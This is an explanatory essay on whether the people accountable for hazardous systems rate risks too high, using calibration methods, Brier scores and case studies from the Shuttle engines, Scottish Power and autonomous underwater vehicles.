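# Overestimated risk ratings from the people accountable for a system, and how to correct them

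## What it means for a risk rating to be too high

People who build, run or license a hazardous system often have to estimate how likely it is to do harm. An engineer estimates the chance that a valve will stick, and the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model estimates the chance that the model will help someone carry out an attack. A *risk rating* is an estimate of the probability of a defined harm over a defined period or number of uses, given as a number or as a category such as "medium". An *accountable rater* is someone who gives such a rating and will have to answer for the system if it does harm. An *independent rater* judges the same risk but is not answerable for the system.

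Insurers, regulators and others who must act on a risk rating from the people accountable for a system need to know whether to accept it as given. One hypothesis is that accountable people rate risks too high, because missing a danger would be worse for them than raising a false alarm. Another is that they rate risks too low, because they have come to trust what they control. There is evidence for both, and some of the disagreement arises because people use "too high" to mean several different things.

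### What a figure of 5% leaves open

Nobody can say whether a risk rating is too high or too low until the person giving it specifies the harm, the period and the conditions. Suppose an engineer writes that a pump has a 5% risk of failure. If she means 5% in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in twenty years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she means 5% over the pump's whole life, the pump is far safer. She also hasn't said whether failure means a dripping seal or a burst casing, or whether she assumed clean water at half load.

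The Space Shuttle's engines show how much a risk figure depends on these choices. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the loss of the Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each mission took about 500 seconds of firing, so that came to 1 in 500 *per engine per mission*. The Shuttle had three engines and could abort a flight on two, so the figure for a whole flight had to be calculated separately.

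The definition of failure mattered as much. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Defenders of the engine at NASA wanted to count only a blade that had broken through, and by that definition no engine had failed. Operating conditions mattered too. Engineers supposed that blades took about twice as long to crack at 104% of rated power as at 109%, and heavier payloads would soon require the higher setting.

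In cancer regulation, a "lifetime" risk means the risk from seventy years of continuous exposure, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A resident who moves away after ten years faces a different risk, although the term sounds as if it describes an ordinary person over an ordinary life.

To be too high, a rating also has to be a forecast rather than a target. NASA officials wrote that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. A target written as a probability can't be checked against outcomes the way a forecast can.

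### Who is answerable, and for what

"Accountable" covers at least four jobs. The *builder* designs or makes the system and knows its weak points from design drawings and tests. The *operator* runs it from day to day and sees the small faults. The *owner* has money, a mission or a reputation that depends on its use. The *approver* decides whether anyone may use it, and may be a government agency or a committee inside the firm.

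The four stand to lose different things, which people often obscure by calling them all "the experts" or "the insiders". An owner loses revenue when a system stays idle, while an approver may lose nothing from a delay and a great deal from a disaster. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to the error of approving a harmful drug, compared with the error of keeping a useful one off the market, and that its wish to avoid blame makes the imbalance worse. A drug's manufacturer is equally accountable for it but has a commercial reason to weight the two errors the other way, so a finding about approvers may not apply to builders.

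One organisation can also fill several roles. NASA owned the Shuttle, flew it and decided when it was fit to fly, while an outside company, Rocketdyne, built the main engines. An AI company that trains a model, serves it to customers and decides under its own rules whether to release it fills all four roles. It then helps to ask which role the person who gave the rating was filling.

### Four ways for a rating to come out high

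Suppose a type of valve sticks in 2% of valve-years over the long run. Four engineers each rate one of these valves, and each leaves an entry in the plant's risk register that a reader takes to mean 5% or more.

- One believes that the chance is 5% and writes 5%.
- One believes that it is 2% and writes 5%, without saying so.
- One writes "best estimate 2%; use 5% for planning".
- One believes that it is 2% and ticks "high", because on this plant's form "high" starts at 1%.

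Only the engineer who believes 5% has made a mistake about valves. A rater's *best estimate* is the probability they believe, with no margin added for safety. A *conservative estimate* is one the rater has deliberately shifted toward higher risk.

Motives can lead people to mistaken beliefs. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, distinguish faulty mental processes from motivational biases, which are distortions that arise because a person finds an outcome desirable or undesirable. In one bias they list, the wish to be cautious about a harm affects the estimate of its probability. They add that motivational biases can be unconscious. An engineer who began by padding her figures may sincerely believe them years later.

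That makes it hard to tell an honest mistake from a padded report. In weather forecasting, Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, used "consistency" for the match between what a forecaster believes and what the forecaster issues, and "quality" for the match between forecasts and what then happened. When Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, checked 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City, they could measure quality but not consistency, because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements. The user of a risk rating is usually in the same position. A record of outcomes may show that the ratings were too high, but not whether the rater believed them.

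A declared margin is different, and may be good policy. If an unexpected failure would kill people and an unnecessary inspection would take an afternoon, a manager has reason to plan for more risk than she expects. Nichols and Zeckhauser made the classic objection in *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 critique of cancer regulation in the United States. They accept that regulators may want to be cautious, but object that scientists build this caution into the estimate of the risk, when it belongs in the decision about what to do. They wrote that decision-makers at the Environmental Protection Agency rarely saw the most likely figure, and usually got only a "plausible upper bound".

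Suppose a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an analyst sets each of them at twice its expected value. The resulting estimate is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning chemical, analysts tried two alternative values for each of three factors and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. The margin also varies from one assessment to the next, so a small risk with a large margin can be rated above a larger risk estimated without one. These are objections to margins that several people add at different stages without telling one another. They don't apply to the engineer who wrote down both 2% and 5%, because her reader can remove the margin.

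Risk categories can mislead readers even when they are used correctly. If an engineer follows the form and ticks "high", and a reader takes that to mean something like one in ten, any error is the reader's. A broader definition of harm can have a similar effect. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe how the Environmental Protection Agency counted benign as well as malignant tumours in laboratory animals, on the grounds that benign ones may progress. Most never do, so a reader who takes the resulting figure for a rate of malignant cancer will think the substance more dangerous than it is.

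### Calibration

Comparing a batch of a rater's probabilities with what happened shows whether they are too high. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated rater puts at 10% occurs.

People *overestimate* a risk when the probabilities they state are higher, on average, than the observed frequencies. Suppose an engineer gives each of 100 components a 5% chance of failing within a year. If she is well calibrated, about five should fail. If only two fail, her stated probability was two and a half times the observed frequency. A single batch could be luck, which a statistical test can assess, but if the same thing keeps happening in batch after batch, she overestimates the risk.

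Two of the 100 components failed and 98 survived, but no single outcome shows whether 5% was too low or too high for that component. A probability strictly between 0 and 100% is compatible with either outcome in a single case, so the test needs a batch.

The average can also mislead. Brooks and Doswell give the example of a forecaster who is 20°F too warm five times and 20°F too cold five times, so the mean error is zero. An engineer who rates sound components too high and weak ones too low can also have a mean error of zero. Even good calibration doesn't make a rating useful. If our engineer had rated all 100 components at 2%, she would have matched the outcome exactly without indicating which two to replace.

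For major accidents there may be no batch at all. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that such accidents are too rare for past statistics to be a good guide, so people rely on expert judgement where it is hardest to check. They also report a dispute over whether a risk estimate can be right or wrong. Realists think estimating a risk is like guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where there is a true number even if nobody ever counts them. Others hold that a risk assessment records how people justified a decision, and that accuracy is the wrong test for it. Rae and Alexander's answer seems sensible to adopt here. Accuracy doesn't apply if the document only explains a decision already taken, but the figure has to describe the world once somebody uses it to decide what to do next.

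### Neighbouring ideas that go by similar names

*Overconfidence* means stating a range or a probability with more certainty than one's record justifies. Suppose someone says, with 90% confidence, that Rae and Alexander's jar holds between 240 and 260 marbles. If that person's 90% claims turn out right less than 90% of the time, the person is overconfident. This is common. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* cites studies in which people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. An overconfident risk rating can be too high or too low. If a valve's annual failure rate is 2%, an engineer who is sure that it lies between 4% and 6% is overconfident and rates the risk too high, while a colleague who is sure that it lies between 0.1% and 0.2% is also overconfident but rates it much too low.

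Searching the psychological literature for "overestimation" can mislead, because Moore and Healy use the word for a person's inflated view of their own performance, ability or control. An operator who overestimates his own ability to prevent accidents will underestimate the chance of one.

A risk-averse person will give something up to avoid a gamble, and may do so even when their beliefs about the odds are accurate. A manager who shuts down a plant over a 2% risk may still believe the risk is 2%. The economist Nick Barberis makes the same distinction for rare events, between overestimating how often they happen and giving them extra weight in a decision.

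People can overestimate a risk and still act as if it were small. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) had 24 students choose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always lost 3 points. The other usually lost nothing but lost 20 points in 15 of the 100 rounds. In the second half of the game, the students also estimated the chance of the large loss on the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, when the frequency they had observed was about 16%. At 27%, the risky button would lose an average of 5.4 points a round, compared with 3 for the safe one, yet they pressed it in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students individually showed both the overestimate and the preference for the risky button. The stakes were tiny (100 points were worth about 18 US cents), so we can't infer from the experiment how a plant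 manager would behave, but it does show that taking a risk doesn't prove that someone thinks it is unlikely to end badly.

"Conservatism" is the most confusing term, because psychologists use it for something unrelated to safety margins. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, compared how much people changed their opinions with how much they should have under Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief given new data. People usually changed their opinions in the right direction but by too little, and psychologists call this shortfall conservatism. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated as a first approximation that it takes two to five observations to shift a person's opinion as much as one observation should.

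In an invented case, an operator thinks a new device is equally likely to come from a good batch, which fails in 1% of uses, or a bad one, which fails in 10%, so she rates the risk of failure on the next use at 5.5%. She then sees 20 uses without a failure. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a bad batch drops to about 13%, and her rating should fall to 2.2%. If those 20 uses move her only as much as four to ten should, her rating will fall only to between 4.7% and 3.5%. It will be too high even though she has added no margin and has no motive to exaggerate. Had the device failed several times, the same conservatism would have left her rating too low. The effect may be milder in practice, since Phillips and Edwards found less conservatism when each piece of evidence was weaker, and one use without a failure is very weak evidence of which batch a fairly reliable device came from.

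### The opposite hypothesis

There are good reasons to expect accountable people to rate risks too low. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list wishful thinking alongside the prudent bias, citing evidence from project budgets and schedules. They note that estimates of software project length are often too optimistic even when nobody gains by misstating them. A builder who has spent ten years on an engine wants it to work. Control may add to this optimism, though Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their control mainly when they have little of it and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot.

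In the best-known example, Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne put it at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and the NASA management above them at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for the agency thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, which was higher than the estimates from all three accountable groups.

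This evidence has limits. Feynman gathered some of these views in informal interviews after the Challenger was lost, when an outsider might well have been gloomier than before. There was only one consultant, and nobody has shown that he was right. Feynman also doesn't say whether all four had the same kind of failure in mind. But these doubts are unlikely to explain a gap of a thousandfold or more between the consultant and the managers. The Marshall engineers, who were also accountable, differed from the consultant by a factor of only three to six.

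## Checking ratings against what happened

Anyone who has old ratings and a record of what happened afterwards can check whether the ratings were too high. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the mistakes come earlier, in deciding what counts as an event and which ratings to include.

### The check, step by step

1. Fix the event. Write down the harm, the period and the conditions, and decide what will count as an occurrence before looking at the outcomes. Rae and Alexander recount how critics attacked the psychologist Paul Slovic's early studies of risk perception, partly because the researchers had not settled the "correct" values in advance.
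2. Collect the ratings that people made beforehand, including those for systems that never gave trouble. An investigator who pulls only the files on failed components will find that every rating below 100% looks too low.
3. Add the ratings up. The total is the number of events the raters expected. Ten components at 20% and fifty at 2% make three expected failures.
4. Compare the total with the count, allowing for luck. The engineer who gave 100 components a 5% chance of failure expected five failures and saw two. If 5% was right and the failures were independent, she would see two or fewer about 12% of the time, so one batch proves little. If the next 100 components also produce two failures, the chance of so few in both batches together is under 3%. Failures with a common cause, such as a bad delivery of seals, come in clusters and leave more room for luck.
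5. Compare again within bands of similar ratings, because errors can cancel in the total. Suppose an engineer rates 50 components at 2% and 50 at 20%, which makes 11 expected failures, and 11 fail. If six of them come from the first group and five from the second, she rated the first group far too low and the second twice too high.

Researchers have seldom carried out this check when comparing experts with lay people. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight such studies, none of which indicated whether the risk estimates were accurate.

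### The Brier score

Forecasters often sum up a record in one number, the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each rating, take the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The engineer with 100 components scores 0.0205, the average of 0.05² for each of the 98 survivors and 0.95² for each of the two failures.

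If we group together all the ratings that share the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration part is (1/N) Σ n(p − f)², where n is the number of ratings in a group, p the probability they share and f the frequency with which the event happened in that group. It is zero when every stated probability matches its observed frequency. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency, so it is higher for a rater who can tell risky items from safe ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event was. Our engineer's calibration part is (0.05 − 0.02)², or 0.0009. Her resolution is zero because she gave every component the same rating. The uncertainty is 0.0196.

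The score is poor at detecting overestimation for two reasons. Squaring hides the direction of the error, so the calibration part of her score would have been the same if eight components had failed instead of two. And when events are rare, errors that matter a great deal barely change the score. She overstated the risk by a factor of two and a half, which added less than 5% to her score. The ratio of expected to observed events shows more clearly whether ratings are too high.

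### Repairs to a robot submarine

The ISE Explorer is an autonomous underwater vehicle that travels under the Arctic ice without a crew or a cable. Trials in easier conditions had revealed 54 faults, and in January 2010 five experts met to judge how likely each planned repair was to eliminate its fault. They were accountable raters because they were the vehicle's developers and most experienced users. They agreed on a single probability for each repair. Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments in Assessing the Impact of Risk*, list 45 of these faults and record which ones recurred in 20 later missions by this vehicle and an identical one that the same team operated.

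Subtracting each figure from 1 gives the panel's probability that the fault would survive the repair. Over the 45 faults, these probabilities add up to 12.6 expected recurrences, compared with five actual ones.

| Panel's chance that the fault would survive | Faults | Expected to survive | Recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 22 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 20–40% | 8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 60–100% | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
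| All | 45 | 12.6 | 5 |

The panel seems to have been too pessimistic in every band, and by a factor of two and a half overall. If the faults were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be about 2.3, so the shortfall of 7.6 is hard to explain by luck. The panel did know which faults to worry about, since all five that recurred were among the 15 whose repairs it had given a chance of 0.5 or less.

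The Brier score reflects both facts. If we treat the panel's figures as forecasts of recurrence, the score is 0.121, which is 0.060 for calibration, minus 0.037 for resolution, plus 0.099 for uncertainty. Someone who gave every fault the same one-in-nine chance would have done better than the panel, scoring 0.099, although nobody knew that frequency in advance. Several of the groups contain only one fault, so chance inflates the calibration part.

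But the panel was judging whether a repair would remove a fault, not whether the fault would recur. A fault can remain in a vehicle without any visible effect, especially on a short mission, and nine of the 20 missions lasted less than three hours.

The table of faults gives a rough idea of how often that happened. For five of them, it records neither the planned repair nor a substitute. Three of the five recurred, so an unrepaired fault seems to have had about a 60% chance of showing up again. For the other 40 faults, the panel's figures imply that 9.5 survived. At 60%, between five and six of those would have recurred, but only two did. The gap that remains is small enough to be due to chance.

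The 60% figure is uncertain. Two of the three unrepaired faults that recurred did so on the same three missions. Each time, the team logged both under one new fault number, so they may have been a single problem counted twice. The information about repairs also came from a second workshop in July 2011, after the missions, when the experts knew how they had gone. The experts described one repair as fully robust in the field even though its fault had recurred.

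Some of the panel's figures were also for repairs that nobody made. The panel gave one planned repair no chance of working. The team then tried a different repair and tested it, and the fault did not return. The calculation counts the panel's figure as a false alarm, but the panel may have been right about the original plan.

Brito and Dawson themselves conclude the opposite. They write that their experts "tended to underestimate the risks", and that experts overestimate the chance that a repair will succeed. They take the second claim from a 2018 paper by Brito and Griffiths on updating risk estimates for underwater vehicles, and do not repeat its calculation.

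Their own analysis is a regression to find what predicts whether a fault will recur on a given mission. Both the panel's figure and the effort that went into the repair helped to predict this. That is a reason to think the panel left out something useful, but it doesn't establish whether its figures were too high or too low on average. If anything, the fitted equation suggests that the panel was not too optimistic. For a repair that the panel put at 0.5 and that took very little effort, the equation gives about a 98.5% chance of no recurrence on any one mission, or 74% over all 20, though the coefficients are very uncertain.

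Brito and Dawson suggest that the experts expected the repairs to get more work than they did. The two faults that kept recurring together fit this explanation, because the team spent almost no effort on them and recorded no repair. A panel can be right about what a repair would achieve and still mislead someone who assumes the repair will be made. The case is weak evidence that the experts were mildly pessimistic about the repairs, and the fault table doesn't support the paper's claim that they were optimistic.

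### When the harm is rare

The Explorer's faults were common enough to count, but the count for a rare harm is usually zero, so we have to judge how much we can infer from a clean record.

Suppose a system has run n times without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n.

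After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Those trials are only weak evidence against a rating of 1%, since a system with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. Showing that a 1% rating is too high takes about 300 trials without a failure, and for a rating of 1 in 10,000 it takes about 30,000. The Shuttle engine tests that Feynman examined amounted to about 500 missions' worth of firing. Even if no engine had failed in those tests, the failure rate could still have been as high as 0.6% per mission, so the tests could not have ruled out the Marshall engineers' estimate of 1 in 300.

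It is much easier to show that a risk rating is too low than that it is too high. If an engineer rates a failure at 1 in 10,000 per use and it happens within the first hundred uses, either she was wrong or something with a 1% chance has occurred. But if she overestimates the risk of a rare harm, she may go a whole career without seeing enough evidence to prove her wrong. So we should expect most well-known mistakes in risk ratings to be underestimates, whichever error is more common.

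Ratings are easier to check when pooled, and the pool can include different ratings of different systems. If the ratings are accurate and independent, the chance of seeing no events at all is roughly e^(−S), where S is the sum of the ratings. When S is 3, that chance is about 1 in 20, so if nothing has happened, there is reason to suspect that the ratings were too high as a group. Sixty systems rated at 5% give a sum of 3, as do 300 rated at 1%.

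For some systems, even pooling won't produce enough data. Rae and Alexander point out that standards for safety-critical systems set target failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate, even in the least demanding category of the international standard IEC 61508. People who rate such systems never learn how accurate their ratings were. Rae and Alexander conclude that these ratings, even when given as probabilities, are in practice endorsements of the design and the process behind it.

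### Small probabilities in bulk

Mosleh and Feldman (2016) pooled many old expert judgements in *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, a paper presented at PSAM 13, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment. The judgements came from collections from the Delft University of Technology and the University of Maryland, in which experts had estimated quantities whose true values later became known. Most were physical quantities, such as the size of pumice fragments from a volcano, but 529 predictions, in 67 records, concerned probabilities or frequencies, such as the chance that an attack on a computer system would succeed.

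They divided each true value by the expert's middle estimate and weighted the results so that each of the nine subject areas counted equally. Nearly half of the probability estimates were wrong by a factor of two or more, compared with 31% of the physical ones. About 11% of the probability estimates were at least ten times too high and about 8% at least ten times too low. Underestimates were more common among errors of a hundredfold or more, with 3.5% too low and 2% too high.

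A range that covers the true value 80% of the time has to run from 0.08 to 7 times the estimate. For a rating of 1%, that is 0.08% to 7%. For 90% coverage, the range has to run from 0.02 to 36 times the estimate.

Whether experts tended to overestimate or underestimate depended on how small the true probability was. When it was about 1 in 100,000, they were off by at least a factor of two around 90% of the time, and they were at least twice as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. The chance of a tenfold error was nearly 60%. When the true probability was 1 in 10, twofold errors were evenly split between overestimates and underestimates, but fivefold underestimates (16%) were more common than fivefold overestimates (9%).

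The results don't imply that someone who receives a very small risk rating should lower it, because Mosleh and Feldman sorted the cases by true value and the user of a rating knows only the rating. Sorting by true value can make a rater seem to exaggerate small risks when she just can't tell the cases apart. For example, the operator who rated a device at 5.5% because she could not tell the 1% batch from the 10% batch is perfectly calibrated if half of her devices come from each. Yet her rating is more than five times the true risk for the good devices and just over half the true risk for the bad ones.

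The data are also sparse for the rarest events, where they matter most. Only a handful of the 67 records cover those events, and Mosleh and Feldman warn that their fitted curves are less accurate there. They also did not separate experts who were accountable for a system from those who were not. Their analysis is a good guide to how large an error to expect in an expert's probability, but it can't show whether accountability raises the estimate.

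### Failures that a warning prevented

Suppose an engineer rates each of ten pumps at a 30% chance of failing within the year, the owner has all ten rebuilt because of her ratings, and none fails. If her ratings applied to the rebuilt pumps, we would expect three failures, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 3%. But she rated the pumps before they were rebuilt, and nobody will ever know how many would have failed without the work.

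The better an organisation is at acting on warnings, the more pessimistic its engineers will look, because repairs prevent failures they warned about. Grouping the ratings into bands makes this worse. Owners spend their repair money on the items with the highest ratings, so the low ratings will match the outcomes while the high ones look inflated. The same pattern would appear if the engineers really did exaggerate large risks.

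An analyst can recover some of the missing evidence by asking for two ratings, one for the system if nobody intervenes and one for the system after the planned repair. The second can be checked in the ordinary way if someone records whether the repair took place. The analyst can also examine the parts removed during a repair. The engineer's warning looks reasonable if seven of the ten old pumps have badly worn bearings, but not if all ten are like new. Worn pumps can keep running, so the analyst still has to judge how many of them would have broken down within the year.

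Warnings that nobody acted on can be a biased test of risk ratings, because managers don't ignore warnings at random. They may set aside the ones they find least believable, and if their judgment is good, the neglected items will fail less often than the repaired ones would have. Where a failure would do little harm, the owner can remove this bias by leaving a random selection of the flagged items alone. If an engineer gives each of 100 cheap valves a 20% chance of failing, and the owner leaves 20 of them in service, chosen at random, about four should fail if the ratings are accurate. No one could run that trial with a part whose failure would kill people.

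## Evidence from engineers and operators of machines

### Scottish Power

Scottish Power, a British energy company, asks hundreds of engineers every year to rate the risks to the power-station equipment they are responsible for. If accountability makes people rate risks too high, these engineers' scores should be too high. *Quantifying Intra-Organisational Risks*, by Anderson, Walls and colleagues, describes how the company collects the scores and where the process goes wrong. Two of the five researchers worked for the company.

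Each engineer scores an event's probability from 1 ("remote") to 5 ("certain") and its severity from 1 (a minor injury) to 5 (a death). The company uses the product of the two scores to help decide which repairs and spare parts to pay for. It knew that the engineers' scores might not match senior managers' priorities, and Anderson and colleagues mention a "potential for bias" between the two groups. They give no figures and don't say who rated the risks higher. They say only that engineers know their own plant while managers see the whole company, which could lead either group to rate the risks higher.

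The researchers interviewed a handful of engineers, each with at least 20 years' experience. The engineers knew that a high score could bring investment to their own plant, which gave them a reason to exaggerate other than fear of blame. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had exaggerated for this reason.

It would be hard to check these scores against later breakdowns. Reviewers sometimes changed the scores for the top risks without telling the engineers who had given them, so a comparison might test the reviewer's judgement rather than the engineer's. The company's documents also attached different probabilities to the same verbal label, and engineers counted exposure differently. When three assets each had to run for 20 years without incident, one engineer treated this as 60 years of operation and another as 20.

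Anderson and colleagues compared the company's staff with outsiders, but on questions unrelated to power stations. The participants were about 50 of the staff who enter risk scores and about 105 part-time business students, all of whom had full-time jobs, many in engineering. One question, asked before the 2012 Olympics, was how likely China was to win a medal in a randomly chosen event. When people had to write down a probability directly, only 38% of the staff and 21% of the students gave a figure below the true one. They also gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The range contained it for 39% of the staff and 47% of the students.

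The direct answers had a mean squared error of 1.56, which is impossible for probabilities between 0 and 1, so either some people wrote numbers above 1 or the calculation contains a mistake. When people marked a point on a printed scale instead, their answers were lower and closer to the truth. The researchers were surprised to find no major systematic difference between staff and students. The staff at Scottish Power were not accountable for China's medals, so the high answers must have had some other cause. An analyst who finds high ratings from accountable engineers should first ask whether other people would have given equally high ratings on the same form.

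### Autosub3

Autosub3 is a robot submarine that the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton designed and operated. The centre planned to send it under the ice shelf at Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in early 2009. An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet, and a vehicle that breaks down beneath one will almost certainly be lost.

In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) listed 63 faults that the vehicle had developed on earlier missions. They asked outside experts how likely each fault was to cause the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Eight experts, none of whom had ever worked for the Centre, answered in this form.

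The experts in Brito and Griffiths' *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* disagreed widely. Their average ratings ran from 7% to 39% for the ice shelf and from 0.2% to 7% for open water, which is a much wider range in proportion. Rob McEwen gave the highest average rating for the ice shelf but one of the lowest for open water, so calling him simply a pessimist would be misleading.

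Some of the disagreement arose because the experts interpreted the same fault differently. Before one launch, the crew noticed that the propulsion motor felt rough when they turned it by hand, and replaced the bearings. Five experts put the risk of loss below 3%, but two gave very high ratings because they assumed the fault had appeared mid-mission.

Brito and colleagues recommended that the experts reconsider ratings like these. They queried only risks that individual experts had rated higher than the others had, and they expected the revised results to be more optimistic. If reviewers question only the high ratings, the total can only fall, whatever the true risk is. Here, the campaign estimates in Brito and Griffiths's later account match the original ones, so no revision seems to have affected them.

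The open-water ratings allow a rough check, because the faults had occurred in open water and the Centre had recovered the vehicle every time. On average, an expert's 63 ratings add up to about 1.4 expected losses, which implies roughly a one-in-four chance of no loss. Dana Yoerger's ratings were the highest and look too high, since they imply about 4.5 losses and only about a 1% chance of none. The check is biased toward that conclusion, because nobody would have compiled this list if the vehicle had sunk after the tenth fault. Still, Yoerger's ratings are the clearest sign of overestimation in the Autosub3 data, and he was not accountable for the vehicle.

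#### An insider and the outsiders on the same faults

The Centre's own specialists rated six later faults, which the outsiders never saw, so their ratings can't be compared with the outsiders'. But Gwyn Griffiths, who worked at the Centre and helped run the study, had already rated the original 63 faults. Critics had called an earlier exercise of his too insular because he was the only expert, which was one reason for bringing in outsiders.

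To turn the ratings into a risk for a whole campaign, Brito and colleagues adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, by replacing time with distance. Each fault reduces the estimated chance of surviving beyond the distance at which it occurred. The reduction is the fault's rating divided by the number of missions that got at least that far. If 20 missions reached 10 kilometres and one had a fault there rated 40%, the chance of surviving beyond that point falls by 0.4/20, or 2%.

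Griffiths used a cruder version that treated each fault as either a certain loss or no loss. He counted only faults he thought had more than a 70% chance of destroying the vehicle under an ice shelf for his low estimate, and those above 25% for his high estimate. The outsiders' low and high estimates come from dividing the outsiders into optimists and pessimists.

| Planned campaign | Griffiths's estimate of loss | Outsiders' estimate of loss | Risk the owner would accept |
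|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 33–48% | 26–56% | 10% |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 44–64% | 40–81% | 17% |
| Full, no sea ice | 54–80% | 53–86% | 20% |
| Full, with sea ice | 65–84% | 64–96% | 23% |

In every row, the insider's range lies within the outsiders' range. Brito and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to each set of ratings. With this method, Griffiths's low estimates were 12 to 17 percentage points above the outsiders', and his high estimates were within 5 points of theirs. He seems to have been about as worried as they were, or slightly more. But he was one person, and treating every fault as either harmless or fatal could have raised or lowered his totals. He had also written the fault descriptions that the outsiders relied on.

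#### The campaign

All these estimates were far above what the Centre's director, who was answerable for the vehicle, would accept. The team redesigned a faulty actuator and, because many faults appeared early, planned to monitor the vehicle for the first 28 to 48 kilometres of each mission before letting it go under the ice. They chose these distances so that the risk calculated from the optimists' ratings alone would match the director's limits. For the ice shelf, the optimists were two of the eight experts. The 10% to 23% in the last column therefore show how much risk the director would tolerate and are not independent forecasts.

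There was no sea ice when the ship arrived, and Autosub3 survived all eight of its missions, covering 510 kilometres under the ice shelf. On the fifth mission, it hit the ice 55 kilometres in and returned damaged. Three of the Centre's specialists judged that a fault like that had a 58% chance of destroying the vehicle. They then estimated the total risk for the two remaining science missions at 9%. The director approved both, and the vehicle returned from them.

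This outcome is weak evidence of who was right. The pessimists put the risk at 86% for the full campaign without precautions, and even at that risk the vehicle would have had about a one-in-seven chance of surviving.

### Nereid and the pessimists

Nereid-UI is a robot that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution developed to work under polar ice. In June 2012, two years before its first recorded mission, five experts rated 113 ways it might fail during 20 hours under the ice. Brito and Chang (2018), in *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk*, compared these ratings with 16 later missions and concluded that only the pessimists' ratings, not the optimists', fitted the record.

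They combined the ratings using a fault tree, which shows how failures of parts can make the whole system fail. The optimists' middle estimates gave a 55% risk of loss over 20 hours, and the pessimists' gave 91%. If the risk is the same in every hour, these become 18.1% and 45.2% for a five-hour mission. The most likely number of successes in 16 such missions would then be 13 for the optimists and 9 for the pessimists.

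Brito and Chang report that the crew successfully launched and recovered the vehicle in 15 of 16 missions. That is closer to 13 than to 9, but Brito and Chang did not use 15 in their test. They took 15/16 as the chance of success on each mission and calculated a 0.38 chance of exactly 15 successes in 16 missions. They then multiplied 0.38 by 16 and entered the result, 6, as the number of successful missions.

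The multiplication is unjustified because 0.38 is the probability of one particular total, not a success rate. Their chi-square test measures how far observed counts are from predicted ones, and a gap is significant when the result exceeds 3.84. With 6 successes, they got 20.1 for the optimists and 2.3 for the pessimists. With 15, the results are 1.6 for the optimists and 9.1 for the pessimists, which reverses their conclusion.

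Even the corrected test treats every mission as five hours long, though many were much shorter. Its result also depends on what counts as a success. In the slides for their talk, Brito and Chang define failure as the loss of the vehicle. Nereid-UI made a 16th mission, so it must have survived at least the first 15, which lasted just under 50 hours in total. The one unsuccessful mission was probably the 13th, which the crew aborted because of a software configuration error.

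| | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of loss in 20 hours | 55% | 91% |
| Losses expected in 50 hours | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Chance of no loss in 50 hours | 14% | 0.3% |

The optimists' figure may have been too high, though the vehicle's record could also be due to luck. The pessimists' figure was almost certainly too high for the missions the vehicle made, but those may have been easier than the missions the experts had in mind. The experts rated a transit under ice, while four of the 16 missions were half-hour tests of launch and recovery, and Brito and Chang don't say how many of the 50 hours the vehicle spent under ice. The comparison doesn't support their advice to rely on the pessimists for early missions, but it also can't show how dangerous a long trip under the ice would have been.

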